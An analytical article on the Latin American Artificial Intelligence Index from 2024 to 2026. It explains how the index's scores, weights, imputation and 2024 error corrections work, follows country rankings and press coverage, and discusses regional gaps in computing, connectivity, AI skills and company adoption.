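# The Latin American AI Index (ILIA) from 2024 to 2026 and what it shows about the region

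## What the index measures and how its scores are built

The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA, after its Spanish name) compares how countries in Latin America and the Caribbean are doing in artificial intelligence (AI) each year. Each country receives a total score between 0 and 100, which combines its scores on three dimensions. *Enabling factors* are the internet connections, computing power, data and trained people a country needs before it can do much with AI. *Research, development and adoption* covers scientific papers, software and the use of AI by companies, governments and the public. *Governance* covers national AI strategies, laws and membership of international bodies.

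Each dimension divides into sub-dimensions, then indicators, and finally sub-indicators, such as the share of the population with 5G coverage. The fourth and current edition, released on 20 October 2026, has 126 sub-indicators, according to *ILIA 2026*, an article on the Argentine technology news site Canal-AR. The index also groups countries by total score as pioneers (above 60 points), adopters (35 to 60) or explorers (below 35).

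### Makers, money and coverage

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the index and produces it with the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish). *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 edition's method in a long annex to its country profiles. The European Union financed that volume through Global Gateway, its overseas investment strategy.

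Much of the data comes from companies. LinkedIn, the course platform Coursera, the software-hosting site GitHub and the app-market analyst Sensor Tower contributed to the 2025 edition. SCALAC, a network of academic supercomputing centres, supplied the figures on computing, and two consultancies, Foresight and Gidi Consulting, researched particular items. The Coursera, Sensor Tower and SCALAC data are not public, so outsiders cannot recompute those scores. The coordinators also thank staff of Google and Amazon Web Services but do not say what they contributed.

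An advisory committee of 70 members from 18 countries checks the results. Its members also help when a source fails or when an item, such as the count of AI research centres, must be compiled from local documents. For the 2025 edition, they met online on 1 August, then had ten days to comment on the draft.

CENIA's first edition, in 2023, covered 12 countries, and the 2024 and 2025 editions each covered 19. The 2026 edition adds Trinidad and Tobago, for a total of 20, and compares them with five countries outside the region (Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore). TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), a report on a telecommunications news site, describes these five as holding leading places in the global AI value chain.

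The index's purpose has changed along with its coverage. The abstract of CEPAL's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2026) describes the first edition as a baseline of how prepared the region was, the second as a move towards tracking adoption, and the third as being about adoption and human capital.

### From a raw figure to a score

The calculation starts with a raw value, such as the number of visits people in a country make to AI websites. The team then adjusts it so that large and small countries are comparable, usually by dividing by population or using income per head. For some items, it uses other divisors: the economically active population for enrolments in Coursera's AI courses, the number of mobile subscribers for users of generative AI apps, and the number of internet users for website visits.

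Next comes min-max scaling, which places each country between the lowest and the highest value in the group:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the country's adjusted value. The country with the lowest value scores 0 and the one with the highest scores 100. For indicators where lower is better, such as broadband price or connection delay, the team reverses the scale.

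For example, Peru had the most visits to AI websites per internet user in April 2025, at 6.0, and Venezuela had the fewest, at 1.1. Brazil had 3.2, so the formula gives it 100 × (3.2 − 1.1) / (6.0 − 1.1), or about 43 points. The published scores do not follow the formula exactly here. Venezuela should get 0 on this item, but its overall score for AI web traffic, which averages this item with visits to more advanced AI tools, is 24.00, the lowest in the region. The regional averages fit a scale that starts at or near zero better than one that starts at Venezuela's value.

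The last two steps are averaging and weighting. An indicator's score is the plain average of its sub-indicators. Fixed weights then combine indicators into sub-dimensions, sub-dimensions into dimensions, and dimensions into the total. Enabling factors count for 40 percent of the total; research, development and adoption for 35 percent; and governance for 25 percent.

Those are the weights of 2024 and 2025. Argentina's result suggests that they still held in 2026. Canal-AR gives its three dimension scores as 52.7, 48.4 and 70.3, and its total as 55.6:

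$$0.40 \times 52.7 + 0.35 \times 48.4 + 0.25 \times 70.3 = 21.08 + 16.94 + 17.575 = 55.595$$

Equal weights would have given a score of 57.1. A match for one country cannot rule out every other set of weights, and it provides no evidence about the weights at lower levels of the index.

### Scores that depend on the neighbours

A min-max score measures a country's position relative to the rest of the group rather than an absolute amount. If Peru's visits doubled to 12.0 per user and nothing else changed, Brazil's score on that item would drop from 43 to 19. The whole region can also improve without raising its average score, and a new member can change the other countries' scores if it has the highest or lowest value.

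Much of the governance dimension works differently, because the team awards fixed points. A country earns 100 points if it has a personal data law in force and 0 if it doesn't. A national AI strategy earns 100 points for recency if it was adopted in 2024 or 2025, and 33.3 if it dates from 2019 to 2021. All countries could reach 100 on such items, so new laws and strategies across the region raise the regional average in a way that more computers would not.

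The five comparison countries probably do not enter the scaling in 2026. If they did, they would take many of the top scores, and the Latin American countries would score lower on those items. Canal-AR reports that Argentina reached the maximum score for CPU capacity per inhabitant, with about 15,000 TFLOPS. (CPUs are general-purpose processors, and a TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations a second.) On a shared scale, Argentina would need more of this capacity per head than Germany or Singapore, which is hard to believe. Chile's total also suggests that the five countries are excluded. It was 70.19 in 2024, after the makers corrected some spreadsheet errors, and 71.4 in 2026. Adding five much better equipped countries to the scale should have lowered it. This evidence is indirect, though, and a change in the sub-indicators could have masked some of the effect.

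### What counts for how much

Soto and colleagues publish the weights for 2024 and 2025 level by level. Multiplying them through gives each indicator's share of the total score, in percent:

| Dimension | Indicator | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | Connectivity | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| | Computing | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| | Devices | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| | Data | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| | AI literacy | 4.8 | 4.8 |
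| | Professional AI training | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| | Advanced talent | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Research, development and adoption | Research | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| | Innovation | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| | Development | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| | Industry | 6.3 | 2.625 |
| | Government | 4.2 | 2.625 |
| | Generative AI | – | 2.625 |
| | AI web traffic | – | 2.625 |
| Governance | AI strategy | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| | Involvement of society | 3.125 | 3.125 |
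| | Institutions | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| | Part in setting standards | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| | Part in international bodies | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| | AI regulation | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| | Personal data regulation | – | 1.5 |
| | Cybersecurity | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| | Ethics and sustainability | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Research has the largest weight of any single indicator. Whether a country has an AI strategy and how well developed it is count for more than all of its computing power, and more than eight times as much as AI regulation. The index halved the weight of AI regulation in 2025 to give weight to personal data laws, and passing a comprehensive AI law would add little to a country's total score.

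The larger change in 2025 was in how the index scores adoption. Use of AI on the web and in apps had no separate indicator in 2024 and now makes up 5.25 percent of the total score. That weight came from government and from industry, which lost more than half of its own.

Venezuela's adoption score fell from 61.44 in 2024 to 35.17 in 2025, and about 14 of those 26 points come from the new indicators and their weights. Under the 2024 weights (60 percent industry, 40 percent government), its 2025 scores of 72.96 on industry and 13.15 on government would have given an adoption score of 49.04. The new indicators and weights account for about a point and a half of the nearly five-point fall in Venezuela's total score.

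### New and replaced measures

The 2025 edition also changed the sub-indicators. It added the number and combined capacity of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, in the supercomputers that SCALAC has on record. It added enrolments in 100 AI courses on Coursera between June 2020 and July 2025. It used Sensor Tower data to add users, minutes of use and spending for six generative AI apps, including ChatGPT and Gemini. To measure research, it began counting papers at 13 more scientific conferences.

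Some older items stayed in the index but are now measured differently. The 5G item used to be the number of antennas per inhabitant, based on data from Ookla, the company behind Speedtest. Ookla stopped updating those figures after 2023, so the team switched to the share of the population with 5G coverage, using data from the mobile industry association GSMA. The item on internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, used to be the number of points per inhabitant and is now the number per network in the country.

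The most heavily weighted change is to the data indicator, which makes up a tenth of the total score and depends on a single outside source, the Global Data Barometer, which compares how countries publish, manage and govern data. The Barometer's new edition rearranged its items and dropped its pillar on use and impact, so the ILIA team averaged the items in the three remaining pillars itself. The regional average for data then rose from 35.7 to 47.73. ILIA's *enabling factors 2025* page credits this to improvements in capabilities and governance, with Ecuador and Guatemala as examples. Those improvements may explain some of the 12-point rise, but it can't safely be read as progress because the measure changed in the same year. The rise adds 1.2 points to the average country's total, about a third of the region's gain between the corrected 2024 scores and 2025 (39.24 to 42.98).

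Soto and colleagues warn that the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because the differences between them reflect changes in method as well as real changes. The same caution should apply to 2026, since TeleSemana reports that the new edition added the affordability of paid generative AI tools and widened the measures of computing capacity and professional skills.

### Filling the gaps

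Many countries lack data on some sub-indicators. The team uses two main methods to estimate the missing values, a process called imputation.

The first is multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE). The software first puts a placeholder in each gap. It then takes one incomplete sub-indicator, uses data from the other countries to estimate how it relates to similar items, and predicts the missing values. It repeats this for each incomplete sub-indicator, then cycles through them again so that each estimate draws on the improved estimates of the others. The team chose related items from the same family of indicators with rank correlations of 0.66 or more, a threshold that Soto and colleagues call arbitrary.

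Estimating missing values with MICE involves judgement. The software draws each estimate at random from the range that the regression allows. The team runs the procedure for different numbers of rounds, compares the results, and picks a value that looks stable and consistent with the rest of the data. Statisticians who use MICE usually keep several draws, because the spread between them shows how uncertain an estimate is. The team keeps only one, so the index doesn't show that uncertainty.

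Some of the predictors are also odd. The annex lists only total population as a predictor for English skills and for science and engineering graduates. It is hard to see why a country's population would predict how well its people speak English.

The estimates for generative AI apps have a worse problem. Sensor Tower had too little data on Cuba, Honduras and Jamaica, so the team filled the gaps in users, minutes and spending by predicting each measure from the other two. But all three measures come from Sensor Tower and are missing for the same countries, so the regressions had no data on those countries to predict from. The resulting estimates can be little more than random draws around the pattern of the other 16 countries. The effect on the index is limited because the whole generative AI indicator makes up 2.625 percent of the total score.

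The second, cruder method gives a country the value of the country with the closest income per head, or the next closest if that one has no data either. In one case in 2025, the team matched countries by patent applications per million people instead. The Dominican Republic had no figure for research spending, and the figure for its closest match, Venezuela, was too old, so it received the score of the next closest, Guatemala.

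Income matching depends on accurate income figures, and the one for Venezuela looks wrong. The annex, citing the World Bank, puts Venezuela's income per head in 2023 at US$15,943.6, which is more than Mexico's (US$13,790) or Argentina's (US$14,187.5) and just below Costa Rica's (US$16,942) and Chile's (US$17,067.8). In their profile of Venezuela, the same coordinators write that falling real income limits what people can pay for AI tools.

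Another table in the annex lists each country's total output and output per head, both adjusted for local prices. Dividing total output by output per head should give the population, and for 17 of the 19 countries it gives the 2023 population almost exactly. Cuba has no figures. For Venezuela the result is 29.2 million people, but the annex's 2023 count is 28.3 million. So Venezuela's price-adjusted figures come from a different year, and its dollar figure very likely does too. Presumably, the source's last data on Venezuela date from before the country's economic collapse in the 2010s.

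With this figure, the method fills gaps in Venezuela's data from Costa Rica first and then from Chile. With a realistic income, it would probably use much poorer countries. The error also makes Venezuela the second choice for filling gaps in the data for Chile, Costa Rica, Argentina and Mexico. It affects the MICE estimates for early science education and AI engineering skills too, because they use income per head as a predictor. Even if the error raised Venezuela's score, the country still came last in 2025, with 24.65 points.

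## Country rankings from 2024 to 2026 and how governments and the press have used them

Chile has come first in all four editions of the index. Brazil and Uruguay held second and third place from 2024 to 2026, and no other country passed the 60 points needed to rank as a pioneer in those years. Most of the movement is further down the ranking. The table gives total scores, with ranks in brackets. 2024 appears twice because the index's makers later found mistakes in that year's calculations and issued new scores.

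| Country | 2024 as published | 2024 corrected | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 73.07 (1) | 70.19 (1) | 70.56 (1) | 71.4 (1) |
| Brazil | 69.30 (2) | 64.27 (2) | 67.39 (2) | 68.4 (2) |
| Uruguay | 64.98 (3) | 61.22 (3) | 62.32 (3) | 67.0 (3) |
| Colombia | 52.64 (5) | 49.52 (5) | 55.84 (4) | 56.8 (4) |
| Costa Rica | 43.63 (9) | 41.08 (9) | 53.83 (5) | 56.0 (5) |
| Argentina | 55.77 (4) | 52.63 (4) | 52.98 (6) | 55.6 (6) |
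| Peru | 45.52 (8) | 43.27 (8) | 51.93 (7) | 52.7 (7) |
| Mexico | 51.40 (6) | 48.06 (6) | 47.03 (8) | 52.0 (8) |
| Ecuador | 34.59 (11) | 31.71 (11) | 40.68 (10) | 51.8 (9) |
| Dominican Republic | 46.85 (7) | 44.06 (7) | 44.96 (9) | 45.1 (10) |
| Panama | 37.48 (10) | 35.23 (10) | 38.95 (11) | 39.3 (11) |
| El Salvador | 25.74 (18) | 24.15 (17) | 32.04 (12) | 37.9 (12) |
| Trinidad and Tobago | – | – | – | 35.5 (13) |
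| Paraguay | 31.05 (14) | 29.31 (14) | 31.20 (14) | 32.6 |
| Jamaica | 32.38 (12) | 29.99 (12) | 31.61 (13) | 32.4 |
| Cuba | 27.96 (15) | 24.32 (15) | 28.69 (15) | under 35 |
| Guatemala | 25.90 (17) | 24.30 (16) | 28.44 (16) | under 35 |
| Honduras | 23.73 (19) | 21.89 (19) | 27.39 (17) | under 35 |
| Bolivia | 26.00 (16) | 24.03 (18) | 26.06 (18) | under 35 |
| Venezuela | 31.52 (13) | 29.42 (13) | 24.65 (19) | under 35 |
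| Regional average | 42.08 | 39.24 | 42.98 | – |

The scores for 2024 and 2025 come from Soto and colleagues, and those for 2026 from Canal-AR. The Dominican news site Acento gives the same 2026 scores for the top 13 countries in *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial*, its version of an Inter Press Service story. TeleSemana lists the last five countries as explorers, which means they scored below 35 points.

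### The corrected 2024 scores

The ILIA team did much of the arithmetic for the 2024 edition by hand in Excel. While preparing the 2025 edition, they found several errors in those spreadsheets, and they have since moved much of the work to the programming language Python. Soto and colleagues list the corrections in the annex to the 2025 country profiles.

The first error was that the spreadsheet left two items on participation in scientific conferences out of the research indicator. Few countries in the region are active at these conferences, so putting the items back lowered the average research score from 41.43 to 34.49. Only Chile's research score rose, from 76.85 to 81.99. The changes are consistent with averaging nine items instead of seven, with eight countries scoring 0 on both conference items and Chile scoring 100 on both.

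The second error had a larger effect. The innovation and development sub-dimension has two indicators, but the spreadsheet also included the research indicator, so research counted twice. Brazil scored 86.03 on this sub-dimension and should have scored 52.85. Averaging three indicators instead of two would have given Brazil roughly 60 at most, so the spreadsheet probably added research on top of the other two. The correction lowered the regional average for the sub-dimension from 42.53 to 26.25.

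Research is 14 percent of the total score, and innovation and development together are 10.5 percent. That is enough to account for Brazil's loss of five points:

$$0.14 \times (54.72 - 65.70) + 0.105 \times (52.85 - 86.03) = -1.54 - 3.48 = -5.02$$

The same sum for Chile gives a gain of 0.72 and a loss of 3.60, which matches its overall drop of 2.88.

The third error concerned unicorns, which are private start-ups worth over US$1 billion. The index divides each country's number of unicorns by its population, but some spreadsheet cells had shifted, so several countries got the wrong population. The published values imply that the team divided Brazil's 17 unicorns by about 19.6 million people, which is Chile's population, and Chile's two by about 52 million, which is Colombia's. Brazil therefore scored 100 on this item and Chile 4.43, although Chile has more unicorns per inhabitant. The annex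 gives the example of Colombia's count being divided by Chile's population, but Colombia's value in the annex's table implies a population of about 128 million, which is Mexico's. The makers also found that two of Peru's ethics scores had been swapped, which barely affects its total.

The correction for unicorns has a problem too. Thirteen countries had no unicorns in 2024, so all of them should score 0 after dividing by population, but only Guatemala does in the corrected column. Uruguay has no unicorns but scores 52.84, the second-highest figure in the region. Cuba, also with none, scores 39.27, the same as Brazil, which should score about 79 under the index's scaling formula. Ecuador has one and scores 2.91. Soto and colleagues do not explain these scores. If the scores went into the corrected totals, the effect is probably small. Uruguay's 52.84 would add about 0.4 points to its total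 if the innovation indicator had about as many items in 2024 as the seven it had in 2025.

The annex has a smaller error in the regional average. It lists the corrected average as 39.24, but the 19 corrected scores in the same table average 39.40, so the correction lowered the average by about 2.7 points rather than 2.8.

The correction to the 2024 scores did not change the top 15 places or move any country into another group. Below them, Bolivia dropped from 16th to 18th, behind Guatemala and El Salvador. But the correction greatly affects comparisons between years. Chile's 2026 score of 71.4 is 1.7 points below its published 2024 score of 73.07 but 1.2 points above the corrected 70.19. Whether Brazil, Argentina and the Dominican Republic rose or fell also depends on which 2024 scores are used. The difference is larger for 2025, when eight of the 19 countries scored below their published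 2024 scores but only Mexico and Venezuela scored below their corrected ones.

The index's makers themselves seem to have confused the published scores with the corrected ones. In the main volume of the 2025 edition, Soto and colleagues write that the three pioneers' scores fell slightly from the year before, which is true only when compared with the published 2024 scores. All three rose compared with the corrected scores, which the annex states are the ones used for comparisons in the main volume.

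### What moved the other countries

Costa Rica's rise from ninth to fifth happened entirely in 2025, when its score went up by 12.75 points. It had published a national AI strategy in 2024. Its score for vision and institutions, which covers the strategy, the bodies responsible for AI and the public's part in policy, rose from 6.2 to 87.27. This sub-dimension makes up an eighth of the total score, so it supplied about ten of the nearly thirteen points. (The text of the country profile has 80.8 instead of 87.27, but only the higher figure agrees with the indicator scores beside it. The profile's passage on research and adoption is Argentina's, pasted in by mistake.)

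In 2026 Costa Rica kept fifth place with 56.0 points. It scored 80.5 for governance, 50.5 for enabling factors, and 45.0 for research, development and adoption (Murillo, 2026, *Costa Rica mantiene quinto lugar en índice regional de IA*). More than half of its two-point gain that year came from research, development and adoption.

Argentina's corrected score rose in both years, but the country fell from fourth to sixth because Colombia and Costa Rica rose faster. In 2026 Argentina is ahead of Costa Rica on enabling factors (52.7 against 50.5) and on research, development and adoption (48.4 against 45.0), which together account for three quarters of the total score. Costa Rica still ranks higher, by 0.4 points, because it leads by ten points on governance. Argentina trails there partly because it has not updated its 2019 strategy.

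Mexico fell from sixth in 2024 to eighth in 2025, when it lost about a point and Costa Rica and Peru passed it. It gained five points in 2026 but stayed eighth. Peru, Mexico and Ecuador, in seventh to ninth place, are now within 0.9 points of each other, and Colombia, Costa Rica and Argentina, above them, are within 1.2 points. Correcting a few spreadsheet errors changed countries' 2024 scores by 1.6 to 5 points, so I would not read much into the order within either group.

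Ecuador's score has risen the most, from a corrected 31.71 in 2024 to 51.8 in 2026. About six of the nine points it gained in 2025 came from data and regulation, two areas where the measures had also changed. Its data score nearly doubled, from 30.92 to 58.87, the same year the outside source for that indicator rearranged its items. Its regulation score rose from 23.33 to 66.43, partly because of a new indicator for personal data laws, on which Ecuador scores 100. The other three points came mainly from membership of international bodies, computing and connectivity, skills, and software.

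Ecuador's further 11-point gain in 2026 is harder to explain. In 2025 the country had no national AI strategy and scored 0 on vision and institutions, which can add up to 12.5 points to a country's total. A new strategy could account for most of the gain, but this is a guess based on the index's weights.

Cuba's result shows how much an AI strategy can affect a country's score. Between 2024 and 2025, its scores for infrastructure, data, skills and adoption fell, yet its total rose by 4.37 points. Cuba had published an AI strategy in 2024, and its score for vision and institutions rose from 0 to 47.69. That increase added six points to the total, which would otherwise have fallen.

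The 14 countries with a known score in all three years averaged 44.6 points in 2024 (corrected), 48.7 in 2025 and 51.4 in 2026. All 14 scores rose in 2026, but Ecuador accounted for nearly a third of the combined gain, and the Dominican Republic gained only 0.1 points.

### A Chilean centre that ranks Chile first

Some readers will wonder whether the index favours Chile, because CENIA is a Chilean centre. Safeguards against this include the advisory committee, the outside data and the involvement of ECLAC, which supplied three of the seven coordinators of the 2025 edition. CENIA and ECLAC also published their own errors, including ones that had inflated Chile's total.

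These safeguards are limited because some of the data are private and not all the advisers are independent of the governments the index ranks. Murillo names Marlon Ávalos, of Costa Rica's science ministry, as a committee member, and that ministry wrote the strategy behind most of Costa Rica's rise.

A bias towards Chile could more easily come from the choice of what to count than from altered data, of which the published figures show no sign. For example, leaving out the two conference items would have cut Chile's corrected 2024 lead over Brazil from 5.9 points to 3.7. Chile would still have come first, but by 2026 its lead was only 3.0 points, so a few choices of this kind could decide the order of the top two.

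Dividing by population also helps Chile, which has two unicorns, against Brazil, which has 17. The choice is easy to defend, because without it the largest countries would come first on most items. Some items also depend on local documents, and the team thanks Chile's national research agency and four Chilean universities for their help. It may well find a larger share of what exists in Chile than of what exists in Honduras.

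### What governments have done with the results

ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025), a briefing note on the third edition, calls the index "Consolidated as a Policy-Design Instrument" in its title. The note supports this with remarks made at the launch on 3 October 2025 by representatives of two organisations that make or pay for the index. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's manager, said the index gives countries a common base of information for deciding which AI strategies to carry out. Claudia Gintersdorfer, the EU's ambassador to Chile, called it a roadmap and a compass for the region.

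Chile's science minister at the time, Aldo Valle, spoke about AI in general and warned that it would reproduce inequalities without regulation. At the 2026 launch, his successor, Ximena Lincolao, acknowledged Chile's efforts and said the government was studying how to enter other parts of the industry, such as semiconductors. "We should have started earlier," she added, according to TeleSemana.

Ministers attend launches and talk about policy, and at least one ministry lends a member of staff to the advisory committee. This is evidence of government interest in the index, but much weaker evidence that the index has changed what governments do. ECLAC names no law, budget or programme that a government adopted or altered because of the results, though governments could be using them without saying so at a launch.

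The index gives governments a reason to publish strategies. A country without one can gain up to 12.5 points by writing a recent, detailed strategy, involving the public and setting up a body responsible for it. Costa Rica and Cuba made large gains from their strategies, but the timing doesn't show whether either government had the index in mind.

### Press coverage

News outlets in at least seven countries covered the 2026 edition, and most led with their own country's rank. Zócalo's *México se ubica octavo en Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial* put Mexico's eighth place in the headline, and Murillo did the same with Costa Rica's fifth place. Canal-AR reported Argentina's sixth place along with its lead in one kind of computing power.

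Press coverage of Chile's first place was more critical. In the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, Corvalán's *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (2026) reported that Chile ranked first but trailed countries in Europe and Asia in infrastructure, research and adoption. In Spain, El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) contrasted Chile's lead with Brazil's 92 percent share of the region's processing capacity.

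The headlines and summaries of these articles give no scores for 2024, corrected or otherwise. Where they compare years, they mostly compare ranks, which the correction left unchanged for all the countries concerned. An exception is *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región* (Salazar Gaitán, 2026), an article in the Colombian business daily La República. Its summary correctly reports that Colombia gained one point on 2025, going from 55.84 to 56.8.

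The headline is less accurate, because it presents Colombia's overall rank as its rank in AI adoption. Adoption made up only about a tenth of the total score in 2025, and Costa Rica ranked fourth for adoption that year.

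## Measured gaps in computing, connectivity, talent and business use

Brazil has about a third of the people in the 20 countries in the index, and 87.7 percent of the GPUs. Those chips provide 92 percent of the region's processing capacity, according to TeleSemana and Canal-AR's reports on the 2026 edition. AI researchers are less concentrated, and people across the region download AI apps at a high rate. But few small firms use AI, and the region attracts very little of the world's AI investment.

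### Computing power

The computing data come from SCALAC's inventory of supercomputers. Brazil already led in the 2025 edition, when CEPAL's executive summary put its share of the region's high-performance computing above 90 percent and found that more than half of the countries lacked critical infrastructure. If Brazil has 87.7 percent of the region's GPUs and 92 percent of the capacity, its average GPU provides about 1.6 times as much capacity as the average GPU elsewhere in the region.

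The same summary describes Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia as doing better on GPUs per head. With the 2026 shares, Uruguay and Costa Rica could still be ahead of Brazil on that measure. Uruguay would need only about 1.4 percent of the region's GPUs to match Brazil per person, and Costa Rica about 2 percent, so one large purchase could put either ahead. Colombia can't be ahead, because it has a quarter of Brazil's population and would need about 22 percent, while all the countries other than Brazil have 12.3 percent between them.

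Press reports describe a 29-fold gap differently. Canal-AR reports that the five comparison countries have, on average, about 29 times as many GPUs per million people as the region. TeleSemana compares only Germany and Brazil, and says Germany is 29 times larger without giving a unit.

Canal-AR's version is more likely to be right, partly because it is specific about what is being compared. The two versions can't both be right if TeleSemana means the total number of GPUs. Germany has about 84 million people, so if it had 29 times as many GPUs as Brazil, it would have roughly 190 times the regional number per person. Even if the other four comparison countries had no GPUs, the average of the five would be nearly 40 times the regional number.

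If Canal-AR is right, the gap varies widely within the region. If the regional figure is total GPUs divided by total population, the comparison countries have about 11 times as many GPUs per person as Brazil and almost 160 times as many as the other 19 countries combined.

National totals include supercomputers regardless of who can use them. Some of Brazil's largest belong to the oil company Petrobras, which uses them to process seismic surveys. Counting them makes Brazil look better equipped for AI research than its universities are.

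The inventory also leaves out computing power that companies, universities and governments rent from cloud providers. A firm in Honduras can run a model on chips in Virginia or São Paulo, and none of that capacity would appear in Honduras's total. The full 2025 report from CEPAL includes a case study of this kind of use, in which Amazon's cloud kept the courts of Rio Grande do Sul, in southern Brazil, working after a catastrophic flood. (Amazon is not a neutral example, because its staff helped with the index.)

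At the 2026 launch, Raúl Katz, a former research director at Columbia University's Institute for Tele-Information, said that the region has enough infrastructure for the inference (running already trained models) it is likely to need up to the end of the decade. Rented capacity may explain his assessment. A shortage of GPUs matters most for training large new models, which takes far more chips in one place.

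More computing capacity is coming, though much of it has only been announced. CEPAL's 2025 report counts nearly US$200 million of public investment in data centres and over US$8 billion that private companies have announced for the next ten years. The private investment would average about US$800 million a year across 19 countries if companies build everything they have announced. Only Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico had robust data centre industries in 2025, and only one centre in five met international sustainability standards.

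Training a model also requires data, and open data are scarce in the region. In 2025, Chile scored 66 and Mexico 56.33 on data availability, while 15 of the 19 countries scored below 50, according to ILIA's page on enabling factors.

### Connections and what they cost

According to TeleSemana's report on the 2026 edition, mobile service reaches 95 percent of the region's population, and 80 percent use the internet. 5G networks reach only 28 percent on average.

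The 5G figure of 28 percent measures where operators provide a signal, and many people within range will not have a 5G phone. If the average gives every country equal weight, as the index's average of total scores does, Trinidad and Tobago counts as much as Brazil, and the share of the region's people with 5G coverage could be well above or below 28 percent. Low 5G coverage is a weak explanation for low AI use, since chatbots work well enough over 4G or a fixed line.

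Price is probably the more serious obstacle. A fixed broadband connection costs an average of 4.7 percent of monthly income per head. That is lower than in earlier years, but 17 of the 20 countries are still above the internationally recommended ceiling of 2 percent. Incomes in the region are also very unequal, and for someone who earns half the average, the same connection costs 9.4 percent of monthly income.

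Paid AI tools add to that bill. The index now measures the affordability of these tools too. TeleSemana lists affordability among the barriers that the 2026 edition identifies, but gives no price or share of income. A subscription of US$20 a month would cost roughly 1.7 percent of income per head in Mexico, using the US$13,790 a year that Soto and colleagues give for 2023. In a country with a quarter of Mexico's income, it would cost about 7 percent, which is more than the average price of the broadband connection.

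### Skills and migration

Much of the data on professional skills comes from LinkedIn members' profiles. In 2025 Costa Rica ranked first for professional AI skills. CEPAL's 2025 report found that the region's gap with the world average in AI talent had widened faster since 2022, and attributed a growing outflow of skilled people to this. Departures could equally be widening the gap. A relative gap can also grow while the number of people with AI skills in the region rises, if the rest of the world is learning faster.

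Argentina has done better than the region as a whole. Canal-AR reports that the country was losing professionals with AI skills in 2022 but had a neutral balance in 2025, meaning that arrivals roughly matched departures. Many people may still be leaving, and those who arrive may be less experienced than those who go. Argentina also has the region's highest share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and the share of professionals with AI engineering skills is much higher in Córdoba than in Buenos Aires.

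LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect measure of AI talent. Members choose which skills to list and nobody verifies those skills, so a fashion for adding "AI" to profiles would look like a rise in talent. LinkedIn is also more popular in some countries and professions than in others, and it will miss many people who work informally or have no reason to advertise themselves.

Coursera's figures have a different problem because they count enrolments, which are better evidence of interest in AI than of skill. Someone who signs up for three courses and finishes none could count three times, and a government or university that buys places in bulk could raise a country's figure.

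CEPAL's summary of the 2025 edition reports that AI literacy rates in the region are double those of professional training and four times those of specialised talent. These "rates" are very likely average scores on three of the index's indicators. If so, they don't show that twice as many people have basic AI literacy as have professional training. Scores only rank countries against each other, so a 40 on one indicator and a 20 on another don't show how many people have each kind of skill.

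### Schools, doctorates and researchers

The counts of school curricula, degree programmes and research centres are easier to interpret, and all of them rose in 2026.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with AI in school curricula | 2 | 6 of 19 | 11 of 20 |
| Countries with AI doctoral programmes | – | 8 of 19 | 14 of 20 |
| Countries with an AI research centre | – | 11 of 19 | 13 of 20 |
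| Women's share of AI researchers | 19.8% | 23.6% | 24.8% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from CEPAL's summary, and those for 2026 come from TeleSemana. The research centre counts are calculated from percentages. TeleSemana reports 65 percent of countries for 2026, seven points more than in the previous edition.

Trinidad and Tobago joined the index in 2026 and could account for one country in each of that year's increases. If so, only one of the original 19 countries gained its first AI research centre. The rises in curricula and doctorates are too large to come from the new member alone.

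The doctoral figure warrants the most caution. A ministry can add AI to the curriculum by decree, but a university usually needs years to design a doctorate, hire supervisors and get accreditation. It would be surprising if at least five countries had opened their first AI doctorate within a year. The jump could also come from a broader definition, such as one that includes computer science doctorates with a specialism in AI, or from a more thorough search by local advisers.

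The definition for schools may have loosened as well. CEPAL's 2025 summary refers to countries that integrate "early AI skills" into the curriculum, while TeleSemana describes the 2026 count as countries that include AI content. A short unit within a computing course would meet the second description but might not meet the first. The difference may only be in the wording, and the direction of the change is believable either way, since school systems in many parts of the world have been adding AI. Because the count is based on curricula, it doesn't show how many schools teach the material or whether their teachers have any training in it.

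All 20 countries now have master's programmes in AI, but Katz said at the launch that universities do not produce the professionals the industry will need and have not updated their courses. He recommended short courses like those that companies such as Google provide, and more university teaching outside the big cities.

Research is concentrated in a few countries, though much less so than computing. Brazil and Mexico, with a little over half of the region's population, had 68 percent of its active AI researchers in the 2025 edition. Together with Colombia, Chile and Argentina, they produced 90 percent of the publications. Only seven countries took part in top-tier international conferences, and most of that participation came from Chile and Brazil. Low research spending is one likely reason for the weak results elsewhere. Brazil spends a larger share of GDP on research and development of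 all kinds than any other country in the region, and its share is only 1.19 percent.

Women's share of AI researchers rose by 3.8 percentage points in 2025 and 1.2 in 2026. The index added 13 conferences to its research data in 2025, so part of that year's larger rise may come from counting a different group of people. Papers do not normally state an author's gender, so studies of this kind usually infer it from first names. This produces some errors, and an error of about one point would be as large as the whole change in 2026.

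TeleSemana also reports that the women in the data publish more than the overall average and calls this a paradox. One possible explanation is that women face more obstacles to a research career, so those who remain in the field are unusually productive. Another is that women more often work in countries or specialisms where everyone publishes more.

### Use by companies

Large firms are about four times as likely to use AI as small ones. According to the 2026 edition, 27.6 percent of large firms use it, compared with 12.8 percent of medium-sized firms and 6.8 percent of small firms. Uruguay comes first in all three groups.

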